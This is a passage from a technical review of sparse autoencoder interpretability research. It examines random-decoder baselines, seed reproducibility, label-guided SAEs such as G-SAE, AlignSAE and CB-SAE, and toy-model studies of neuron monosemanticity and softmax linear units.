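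The RAVEL score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 (0 on the first and 1 on the second). One control SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance, and its latents were exactly at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.49 on RAVEL, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. Close scores in that setting show only that neither SAE was much use for editing. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE clearly works, the frozen-decoder SAE beats an edit that does nothing by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does.

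The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE there, but it is not really a random control. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so training can give each decoder direction a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting value is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out decoder directions that point mainly at such concepts, but not ones with a similarity of about 0.6 to them.

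Scores fell as the decoder was allowed to move less. When the required similarity rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69. With a completely frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions, they were 0.56 and 0.43. Most of the loss came from removing the last bit of movement, so small learned adjustments to the decoder seem to matter a great deal for the RAVEL score.

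For purity, the encoder matters more than the decoder, because the encoder determines which inputs activate a latent. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on average for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained one, but training could adjust its encoder freely. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for this score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The description score therefore distinguishes trained latents from random ones much better than the headline comparison suggests. (This test used 200 latents from each SAE and a single run.)

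Even with random encoder weights, some latents are interpretable, and probing reaches an accuracy of 0.64. A more likely explanation than chance is that the language model has already learned to give related inputs similar activations, so the inputs furthest along a random direction often have something in common. Randomizing the encoder removes what the SAE has learned about when a latent should fire, but not what the language model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, but a coincidence in the texts used to select a latent wouldn't carry over to new texts.

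SAEs were also tested on synthetic data, where the true concept directions are known. The data had 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When every concept was equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, where a cosine similarity above 0.8 counted as a match. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some concepts were far more common than others, TopK found 43% and three other types of SAE found 7% to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance.

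The concept frequencies in the experiment help explain the second result. The most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from those alone. The first result is more worrying because no concept was rare. It shows directly that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

### Separating sparsity from learning

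Many of the studies described so far compare latents with raw neurons. Latents are zero on most inputs and neurons usually aren't, so these comparisons partly measure the difference between sparse and dense activation.

Sparsity alone can make a feature look much purer. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs, and a neuron's activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 when the concept is present and 0 when it isn't. If every positive activation counts, only 2% of the inputs that activate the neuron contain the concept. If only activations above 3 count, 79% do. The higher threshold makes the neuron a much purer detector without any training to find a better direction, but the neuron then misses half of the concept's instances.

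Benson and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE for satellite data with an SAE whose decoder was random and frozen. They counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each feature was aligned with. A feature is aligned with a group if it separates at least one of the group's classes from other pixels with an AUC of at least 0.65 in either direction. The raw dimensions of the AlphaEarth embeddings were aligned with a median of 12 groups, while 88% of the latents in the Matryoshka SAE were aligned with at most one. The share was 89% in the SAE with the random decoder, so the improvement over the raw dimensions is not evidence that training the decoder made features more monosemantic.

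The reason is simple arithmetic. If a latent is active on a share $a$ of a class's pixels and on no others, its AUC is

$$a + \frac{1 - a}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{a}{2}$$

This reaches 0.65 only if $a$ is at least 0.3. With 16 of 1,024 latents active per pixel, the average latent is active on 1.6% of pixels. Most latents therefore can't be aligned with any broad concept, and 80% of the Matryoshka latents were aligned with none. These unaligned latents still raise a score that counts latents aligned with "at most one" concept.

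Another score, effective monosemanticity, does even worse. Each aligned feature adds one divided by its number of groups to the total. The frozen decoder scored 167, while a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 149. An untrained random dictionary's score rose from 16 with 64 latents to 133 with 1,024, so the score largely measures the number of latents.

The untrained dictionary is a useful baseline because it has the same width and sparsity as the SAE. It multiplies each embedding by random directions and keeps the largest results. Comparing it with the frozen decoder shows what training the encoder adds, and comparing the frozen decoder with the full SAE shows what training the decoder adds. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 159 map classes at least one feature could detect:

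| Features | Classes detected, AUC 0.60 | Classes detected, AUC 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 151 | 147 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |
| Frozen decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Trained BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |

Training helps at each step, although each row is a single run and some of the differences are small. The raw dimensions still detect the most classes, because a dense feature can be weakly informative about many classes at once. The frozen decoder also comes close to the trained SAEs on MS.

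Reconstruction separates them far more clearly. With 16 active latents, the trained SAE left 2.7% of the variance in AlphaEarth unexplained, while the frozen decoder left 22%. Reconstruction therefore best shows whether the SAE has learned anything, even though it doesn't directly measure concepts.

A random dictionary doesn't show whether the original neurons would score as well as SAE latents if they were equally sparse. Testing that requires a baseline that splits each neuron into its positive and negative halves, keeps only the strongest activations in each half, and scores the halves separately. The threshold is set so that each half is active on the same share of inputs as a typical latent. Applying this threshold to CLIP's neurons before computing the MS, or to Gemma's neurons before computing separability, would show how much of the SAEs' lead in those studies comes from sparsity.

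Benson and colleagues ran a similar test for reconstruction, keeping only the 16 largest values for each pixel. This explained 71% of the variance in AlphaEarth with the raw dimensions and 88% with the principal components, compared with 97% for the trained SAE. Using the same first 16 principal components for every pixel explained only 70%. Choosing different components for each pixel, which requires no learned dictionary, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the SAE's advantage over this fixed set.

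### Training again with other data or another seed

If an SAE finds concepts that really exist in the network, retraining it should find them again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

Two SAEs are compared by finding the one-to-one pairing of their latents with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent can have the same partner in both pairings even if the similarity is only moderate, so strict matches, which require the directions to be close, are also counted. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched latents was 2% with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

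Most benchmark scores barely reflected this. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, and single-latent probing accuracy was about the same. Automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same average scores but almost no latents in common.

The order in which an SAE learns may explain part of this. Korznikov and colleagues followed a JumpReLU SAE through training. After 5% of the steps, it explained 0.80 of the variance, close to its final value of 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting values. An SAE trained on little data may reconstruct well because it uses these near-random directions efficiently, before it has learned better ones.

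However, more data might not bring the matched share close to 100%. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that changing only the random seed produces substantially different latents. The 29% figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds would match. If they matched on 40% of latents, training on 50 million tokens would already give most of the reproducibility available.

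Latents that differ between seeds can still each be pure. Suppose a network represents parrots, eagles, goldfish and sharks with four perpendicular directions, all equally common, and an SAE has only two latents for them. One training run might produce a latent for birds and one for fish. Another might produce one for pets (parrots and goldfish) and one for wild animals (eagles and sharks). Each latent's direction is the average of two animals' directions, rescaled to length 1, so the cosine similarity between any latent from the first run and any from the second is 0.5. No latent would have a strict match in the other run, although each responds to a concept a person could easily name.

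Both runs have the same loss, since each SAE represents every animal with an activation of 0.71 on one latent and a squared error of 0.5. The random starting values therefore decide which solution a run reaches. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it and on all of it converge to the same directions, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that all solutions with the lowest loss have the same latents apart from their order, and the four-animal example doesn't meet it.

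Ghosh and colleagues also cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports this explanation. The latents that change between seeds carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small, reproducible subspaces. This suggests that different runs divide the same subspace differently, as with birds and pets, and that the unstable latents aren't simply noise.

Low reproducibility is therefore weak evidence against the purity of any particular latent. It matters more for claims about the network, because someone might conclude from the first run alone that the network sorts animals into birds and fish, or from the second alone that it sorts them into pets and wild animals. Such a claim needs support from several runs, or from evidence that the network itself uses the distinction.

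## Training sparse autoencoders with concept labels

An ordinary SAE can divide four animals into birds and fish or into pets and wild animals, and its loss doesn't favor either division. Someone who needs a latent for birds can label the birds and train one latent to match the labels. Latents trained this way score much higher on the labelled concepts than those of an ordinary SAE. But a simple classifier trained on the same labels would also detect birds, so it is useful to compare the latents with that classifier too.

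### The Guided Sparse Autoencoder

In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the MLP output of block 25 of a language model and reserved one latent for toxicity. An extra loss term pushed this latent towards 1 on toxic text and 0 on other text. With this term, a decision tree needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach an F1 score of 0.9. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* extended the method to several concepts at once.

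The Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE), which Härle and colleagues introduced together with the FMS, reserves a block of latents, one for each labelled concept. For a token's activation vector $x$, it computes

$$h = W_e x + b_e, \qquad f = \mathrm{Sigmoid}(\mathrm{TopK}(h)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The sigmoid (another name for the logistic function) keeps a latent's activation between 0 and 1, which makes it comparable with a label. With $m$ labelled concepts, the loss is

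$$L = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[y_i \ln f_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - f_i)\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error as a share of the vector's squared length. The second is the binary cross-entropy between the reserved latents and the labels, where $y_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The two terms have equal weight by default.

Suppose a token comes from a toxic text in modern English, and the two labelled concepts are toxicity, with label 1, and Shakespearean style, with label 0. If the reserved latents are at 0.8 and 0.3, the cross-entropy is −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.7)/2 = 0.29. If the activation vector is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6), the reconstruction term is 0.25/25 = 0.01, and the total loss is 0.30. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each latent's value before the sigmoid is $(f_i - y_i)/2$, which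 is −0.10 for toxicity and 0.15 for Shakespeare. Training therefore raises the first latent and lowers the second, with a stronger correction to the second because its error is larger.

If the formula is taken literally, a latent that TopK discards can never indicate that its concept is absent, because TopK sets it to 0 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The code probably avoids this, since the published activations fall close to zero. SCAR applied the sigmoid to the reserved latent's value before TopK, which would solve the problem.

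The labels directly affect only the encoder weights of the reserved latents. Reconstruction alone determines their decoder directions, which matter for steering. The loss trains each reserved latent to detect its concept accurately, but no term stops other latents from encoding the same concept, so the conditioning does not ensure the isolated representation that Härle and colleagues claim. They suggest a penalty on correlations between latents as future work.

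### What a latent can learn from copied labels

One of the three datasets, on personal data, has a label for each word. The other two label whole texts as toxic or harmless, or as Shakespeare or modern English, so Härle and colleagues give each token the label of its text. They argue that tokens in a text often share its meaning, and that the effect of unrelated tokens will average out over a large training set.

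However, the labels average out to the wrong value. Cross-entropy is lowest when a latent's activation equals the share of similar tokens that have the label. If "the" opens as many toxic texts as harmless ones, the activation that minimizes the loss is 0.5, even though the word has nothing to do with toxicity.

Later in a text, the model's activation for "the" also carries information about the words before it, so after an insult, the best latent value for "the" may be close to 1. Copied labels therefore train the latent to estimate whether the text so far belongs to a toxic document, rather than whether the current word is toxic. That may even be more useful for a filter that has to act before the model continues a text, but it would mislead someone who used the latent to find the offensive words.

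The examples in the paper fit this account. Härle and colleagues say the guided toxicity latent detects toxicity throughout each prompt. One prompt starts "So, seriously, please go back to your" and has its only swear word at the end. Llama processes text from left to right, so any activity on the earlier words can't be a response to the swear word. Such activity may reflect the hostile tone of the opening, or the latent may have memorised the prompt if it was in the training data.

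Training on copied labels also rewards detecting anything else that toxic texts in the dataset have in common. If they mention politicians more often than harmless texts do, a politician's name becomes evidence of toxicity. Testing on other texts from the same dataset would not expose this bias, because they share it. The Shakespeare data is less prone to this problem because it pairs each original text with a modern equivalent, so the subject matter stays the same.

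### Results on Llama 3 8B

Härle and colleagues trained guided and ordinary SAEs on activations from Llama 3 8B, taken after block 3 for the Shakespeare dataset and after block 11 for the other two. The ordinary SAEs differ only in that their loss has no label term. Each SAE has 24,576 latents (an expansion factor of 6) and was trained on a single dataset for 100 epochs. $K$ is 2,048, so about 8% of the latents are active on each token, a far larger share than in most of the SAEs discussed so far.

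The accuracies below are for one latent at a time. The third column follows from the published local scores.

| | Ordinary SAE, best latent | Guided SAE, best latent | Guided SAE, next-best latent | FMS@1, ordinary | FMS@1, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespeare | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Privacy (24 labels) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
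| Average | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

With supervision, the latent at the root of the decision tree was the one reserved for that concept for all 26 concepts, so nobody has to search for it. The ordinary SAE needed an average of 41 tree nodes to reach the same accuracy. For usernames, the guided SAE has a capacity of 0.93, a local score of 0.53 and a global score of 0.94, which raises the FMS from 0.26 to 0.68.

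The activations are also easier to interpret. Härle and colleagues used rank-biserial correlation to measure how well the activations separate inputs with and without the concept, where 0 means no separation and 1 is perfect. The correlation averaged 0.59 for the guided SAE and 0.18 for the ordinary one, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.59. In the privacy data, the reserved latents were inactive on words with no privacy label, but some were slightly active on related concepts, such as first and last names.

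The third column of the table is less encouraging. After the guided latent is removed, the next-best latent is still as accurate as the best latent in the ordinary SAE. By this measure, guided training added one good detector but left the concept about as widely spread over the other latents as it is in an ordinary SAE.

Toxicity improved least. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is a more complex concept and that separate labels for hate speech and profanity might work better. Copied labels could also contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the Shakespeare latent also had them and did much better. Another possible cause is that Härle and colleagues made the toxicity labels by splitting scores between 0 and 1 at 0.5, so two almost identical texts can have opposite labels.

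They also varied the block, $K$ and the number of latents, and chose the settings that best reduced toxicity in the model's output, so other settings might give a higher FMS. In earlier tests, giving the label term more weight improved interpretability but slightly worsened reconstruction.

### A stronger ordinary autoencoder

The ordinary SAEs in this comparison are weak. SAEBench's cross-entropy score measures how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when reconstructions replace the real activations, with 1 meaning all of it. Härle and colleagues' ordinary SAEs score between 0.57 and 0.81, and the publicly released SAE for the same model scores 0.99. The released SAE trained on 8.5 billion tokens of general text. Härle and colleagues also fine-tuned it with the guided loss, which took only a few million tokens:

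| FMS@1 | Ordinary SAE | Released SAE | Released SAE, fine-tuned with labels | Guided SAE, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Shakespeare | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

On toxicity, the released SAE slightly outperforms the guided one, even though it was trained without labels. Its best latent is right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for the guided latent. On the other two datasets, training with labels gives a clear improvement over both unsupervised SAEs.

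The released SAE was trained without labels, but the paper presents its scores as results for "pretraining" with the guided method and concludes that fine-tuning leads to higher monosemanticity. In the last two columns, which both involve labels, fine-tuning is better for toxicity and training from scratch is better for the other two concepts.

Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy score only slightly for toxicity and Shakespeare, from 0.99 to about 0.98. The score falls to 0.90 for privacy, where there are 24 concepts to fit.

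Härle and colleagues report that guided SAEs trained from scratch perform about as well as ordinary ones on SAEBench, but the individual results are more mixed. Squared error rose from 0.13 to 0.26 for privacy and from 0.33 to 0.41 for toxicity, while the cross-entropy score improved on two of the three datasets. The absorption fraction rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for toxicity and from 0.06 to 0.41 for privacy. Absorption is a fault, although the paper marks higher values as better. If the numbers are the share of cases with absorption, guided training made it much worse on those two datasets.

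### Comparison with a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. The usual kind, logistic regression, passes the sum through a sigmoid and minimises cross-entropy. A reserved latent does the same, except for TopK and the influence of reconstruction on its weights. That influence can only move the weights away from the values that best fit the labels. A separate probe trained on the same tokens should therefore fit the labels at least as well, and would probably be about as accurate on new texts.

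Härle and colleagues compare G-SAE with an ordinary SAE and four steering methods, but not with a probe trained for detection. A supervised classifier in their appendix is a rough substitute. They made it for other experiments by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise Shakespearean style, and it was right 88% of the time on test data. The guided latent's 89% is about the same, which is impressive for a single unit.

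The FMS can't tell a guided SAE from an ordinary SAE with a probe attached. Take the ordinary SAE and add a classifier as one extra latent, with the same accuracy as the guided latent. After removing it, the best remaining latent is the ordinary SAE's own best. If deeper trees add as little as they do in the guided SAE, the FMS formula gives these scores:

| | Accuracy of the added probe | Best ordinary latent | FMS with the probe added | FMS of the guided SAE |
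|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Shakespeare | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The scores are almost identical, although the probe changes nothing inside the SAE. We should therefore expect adding a good classifier to nearly double the average FMS. The increase is not evidence that the rest of the SAE, at least 99.9% of its latents, has become more monosemantic.

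The guided latents learn from the same kind of label that the FMS uses, and the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts, so a high FMS shows that the latent works on new texts similar to those it was trained on. In 2024, Härle and colleagues also tested SCAR on ToxicChat, a dataset they had not used in training. An FMS calculated on such a dataset would be much better evidence that the latent represents toxicity rather than features of one dataset. Researchers could test whether guidance on one concept helps with others by training an SAE with toxicity labels and measuring its FMS for Shakespeare.

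Guided latents can still be useful. They have a known position and a decoder direction that works alongside the other latents, while a probe provides no decoder. But detection alone doesn't require an SAE, so their advantage over a probe has to come from the effects of changing them. *AxBench* (2025) compares ordinary SAE latents with linear probes and other simple methods in both detection and steering, and any test of guided latents should make the same comparisons.

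Härle and colleagues also recognise that their method needs labels at training time and becomes impractical for large numbers of concepts. They suggest synthetic or semi-automatic labels as a possible solution.

### AlignSAE

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, address the problem of concepts remaining in the other latents. They first train an SAE without labels. Then they continue training with one reserved latent, or slot, per concept and three extra loss terms:

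- An alignment term trains the right slot to be the most active. It uses softmax, which converts the slots' activations into probabilities that add up to 1.
- A decorrelation term penalises correlations between the slots and the other latents.
- A value term trains a small classifier to predict the answer to a question from the slots alone.

The softmax assumes that each input has exactly one concept. It would suit a text that is either toxic or Shakespearean, but if a text were both, the two slots couldn't both exceed 0.5. G-SAE's separate yes-or-no labels don't have this restriction.

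In the main experiment, the concepts were six relations, such as birth date and university, in questions about 1,000 invented people. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on these people's biographies and trained SAEs with 10,000 free latents on its activations. At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of those with unfamiliar wording. At layer 0, it was the most active for only 24% of questions with familiar wording, compared with 17% expected by chance.

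They also tested whether the slots control the answer. In a swap, they add the decoder direction of a different slot while the model answers. For example, adding the university direction to a question about someone's birth date should produce the name of that person's university. Removing each loss term in turn gave these results, with every version at its best steering strength:

| | Right slot, unfamiliar wording | Successful swaps |
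|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| No alignment term | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| No decorrelation term | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| No value term | 0.17 | 0.72 |

(The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the detailed results consistently give about 85%.)

Without the decorrelation term, the slots still detect most relations but almost never control the answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to information about the relation leaking into the other latents. G-SAE has no such term, and adding one would test whether it makes the next-best latents less accurate. The last row shows that slots that identify the relation no better than chance can also control the answer, though this took a steering strength of 100 instead of 2. Surprisingly, removing the value term ruins the slots' accuracy even when the alignment term is still there, possibly because training is unstable.

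The initial training without labels mainly benefits the free latents and hardly matters for the slots. Accuracy on held-out data was 97% without this phase and 95% with it. But skipping it raised reconstruction error by about 60% and made the penalty for latent activity nearly thirteen times as high.

Some of the comparisons with an ordinary SAE exaggerate the difference. Yang and colleagues report that AlignSAE improves the Mutual Information Gap by a factor of nine to infinity, but the infinite values only mean that the ordinary SAE's gap is zero. They also estimate that each concept effectively uses about one latent in AlignSAE and hundreds or thousands in the ordinary SAE. But their measure counts only AlignSAE's reserved slots, so with six slots the result can't exceed six, however much of the concept the 10,000 free latents carry.

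In a harder task with 20 relations, the model has to combine two facts, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" AlignSAE identified the relation perfectly at both steps. A linear probe also reached about 100%, so the slots had no advantage in detection. They did better than the probe at swaps, and that kind of advantage would justify training an SAE with labels.

These results come from one small model and artificial questions, apart from a preliminary test with 91 relations. Yang and colleagues also point out that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from the training objective and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. The same is true of every guided latent, which can show that a concept is readable from the activations but not that the network has a separate unit for it.

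### Discarding latents and adding new ones

G-SAE and AlignSAE keep all of their unlabelled latents. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, remove the worst ones first. Their method, CB-SAE, borrows from concept bottleneck models, which make their predictions from a fixed list of labelled concepts. They start with a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, and proceed in four steps:

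1. Give each latent an interpretability score. A tool called CLIP-Dissect compares the latent's activations with a list of concept names and finds the best match, and the strength of the match is the score.
2. Give each latent a steerability score. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes a blank white image in one word while the latent is held at a high value. The score is the similarity between this word and the latent's concept name.
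3. Add the two scores together and delete all but the best 30,000 latents.
4. Add a new latent for each concept on the user's list that none of the remaining latents represents, and train only the new latents.

A second, smaller CLIP model estimates how strongly each concept is present in an image, so no person has to label the images. The encoder of the new latents learns to match these estimates, and the decoder learns to produce reconstructions from which the encoder can recover them. G-SAE's decoder lacks this concept-based training signal, which improved steerability by 2.9%.

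Kulkarni and colleagues justify the extra latents by showing how many concepts the original SAE misses. Using CLIP-Dissect, they found latents for 96% of the 1,197 concepts in one set, but only 55% of 7,827 concepts from ImageNet and 28% of 20,000 common English words. These figures probably overstate the problem, because each latent gets only one name and many common words don't describe anything visible. If a latent is named "sofa", for example, "couch" counts as missing.

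They then scored each group of latents separately. The steerability scores here come from a version of the test that sets every other latent to zero:

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and added together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from deleting latents. Deletion alone raises average interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238, and the new latents add only 0.006. Steerability is slightly higher without the new latents. The kept latents are unchanged from the original SAE, and their average is high because Kulkarni and colleagues selected them by these scores.

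The MS, which was not used in the selection, rose 8%, from 0.517 to 0.556, while the CLIP-Dissect score rose 58%. The paper's headline 32% improvement in interpretability is the average of the gains on these two scores across three downstream models.

Deleting poor latents can still help someone who has to choose from a list. But removing the lowest-scoring latents raises any average score, so comparisons between SAEs should use the same number of latents or report how many exceed a given score. The added latents are better evidence that supervision helps, because they are much more interpretable than the kept latents, even though the kept ones were selected. The evaluation used a larger CLIP model than the one that supplied the training estimates, which makes the comparison somewhat more independent, but the two models may well make the same mistakes.

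### Labels as a fixed code or a search tool

Two other papers from 2026 use labels in quite different ways. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* starts from a predefined set of concepts for each input and trains only a decoder, using the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. When the labels determine which latents can be active, a high purity score on those labels is guaranteed and therefore uninformative. The paper instead tests whether the learned directions work in new combinations of concepts, which the labels do not guarantee.

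*Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled datasets, instead of descriptions written by a language model, to identify what an SAE's existing latents represent. This requires no retraining, but it can only find concepts for which the SAE already has a good latent. Härle and colleagues' figures suggest that the existing latents would be enough for toxicity but not for personal data, where on average the guided latents are right 91% of the time and the released SAE's best latents only 64%.

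## Training the network itself to be more or less monosemantic

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with or without labels, leave the original network unchanged. If the network's own neurons were monosemantic, people could interpret them directly and wouldn't need an SAE. Researchers have tried to train such networks by changing the starting values, the activation function or the number of connections. They have disagreed about whether monosemantic neurons make a network perform better or worse.

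### Toy networks with known concepts

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on artificial data with 512 concepts. Each input contained eight concepts on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the input into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover the strength of every concept. Each network had one layer, usually of 1,024 neurons, so it usually had more neurons than concepts.

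To score a neuron, they present each concept alone at full strength and divide the neuron's largest response by the sum of its positive responses. For example, responses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 give a score of 1.0/1.5 = 0.67. They call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. This is a strict measure of purity because weak responses add up. A neuron that responds at 1.0 to one concept and at 0.01 to a hundred others scores only 0.5.

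Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 concepts had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons scoring between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the concepts. Polysemanticity brought these networks no benefit, and the course of training determined which solution they reached. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues similarly concluded in 2024 that starting weights can make neurons polysemantic even when the network has room for every concept.

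The monosemantic neurons all had moderately negative biases (the bias is the number a neuron adds to its input before the activation function). A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.125. If a neuron points along one concept's direction and has a bias of 0, it responds at 1 to that concept and at about 0.1 to roughly half of the other 511, so it scores 0.04. A bias of −0.5 removes the responses to other concepts and raises the score to 1. It also reduces the neuron's response to its own concept to 0.5, but the next layer can double that.

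Jermyn and colleagues therefore set the initial biases to around −1. No neuron fires at that level, so the network can't start learning until the biases are closer to zero. They let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons started firing, and switched the shrinkage off for the second half of training. This gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with a loss as low as before or slightly lower. The initial bias had to be below about −0.125 for concepts that appear in one input in 64. In the experiments that met this condition, 30% to 50% of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per concept.

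The effect of negative starting biases on the loss depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, they made no visible difference. With 256 to 512, they raised the loss slightly, and with more than 512 they lowered it. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity results from having too few neurons. Wider layers need more computation, and removing connections at random to reduce it raised the loss so much that ordinary layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

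Testing concepts one at a time may make these neurons look purer than they are. For the earlier neuron with a bias of −0.5, the other concepts in a normal input together shift its pre-activation by about 0.2 in either direction, enough to make it fire wrongly on about 0.7% of inputs. Its own concept is present on 1.6% of inputs and strong enough to make it fire on about half of those, so nearly half of its activations would be false alarms, even though it scores 1. Trained neurons may well do better than this simple one, and testing them on ordinary inputs would measure how much better.

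Even the most monosemantic networks had polysemantic neurons, about as many as the input had dimensions (65 for 64 dimensions, 33 for 32). These neurons mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Monosemantic neurons became rarer as the number of concepts in each input increased, and almost none were left at about 128.

### When sharing a neuron pays

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out when a network with too few neurons should make concepts share them, and when it should ignore some concepts instead. They define a concept's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. If $W_i$ is the vector that represents concept $i$, its capacity is

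$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A concept whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, like the decoder directions in the first section's example, have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 each. Their capacities add up to 2, which is the number of dimensions available and the maximum total for any arrangement.

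A network that minimises its loss gives extra capacity to whichever concept would reduce the loss most. If each addition to a concept's capacity reduces the loss by less than the previous one, the network does better by dividing a dimension among several concepts. If each addition reduces the loss by more, some concepts get a full dimension and the rest get nothing.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to compute the sum of the concepts' squared strengths, weighted by importance. The answer depends on kurtosis, which is high for a concept that is usually absent but sometimes strong. Sharing helps only if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a concept is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, with normally distributed strength, its kurtosis is $3/p$.

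Suppose there are six concepts and three neurons, and each concept is present on 10% of inputs, so the kurtosis is 30. Five concepts have an importance of 1, and the sixth varies. The formulas then give three ranges:

| Importance of the sixth concept | What the network does with it |
|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Ignores it |
| 0.11 to 2.27 | Gives it part of a dimension |
| Above 2.27 | Gives it a dimension of its own |

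If the concepts were always present, the kurtosis would be 3 and sharing would not help the network. Rare concepts are therefore the most likely to share, and most concepts in language are rare.

Capacity measures superposition, not polysemanticity, so a concept can have a full dimension to itself and still be spread across several neurons. Better starting values can fix this without any trade-off, as they did in the toy networks. But if a network has too few dimensions for all its concepts, the only fixes are to drop concepts or add neurons.

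### Softmax linear units

A language model presumably has far more concepts to represent than neurons, so the capacity account predicts that forcing its neurons to be monosemantic would make it worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried it by changing the activation function in the MLP layers to

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax reduces a neuron's output when other neurons are more active. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0), which represents a concept with one neuron, comes out almost unchanged as (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A concept spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1) shrinks to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). This encourages the network to represent each concept with its own neuron.

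On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss in performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's values and divides by their standard deviation. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

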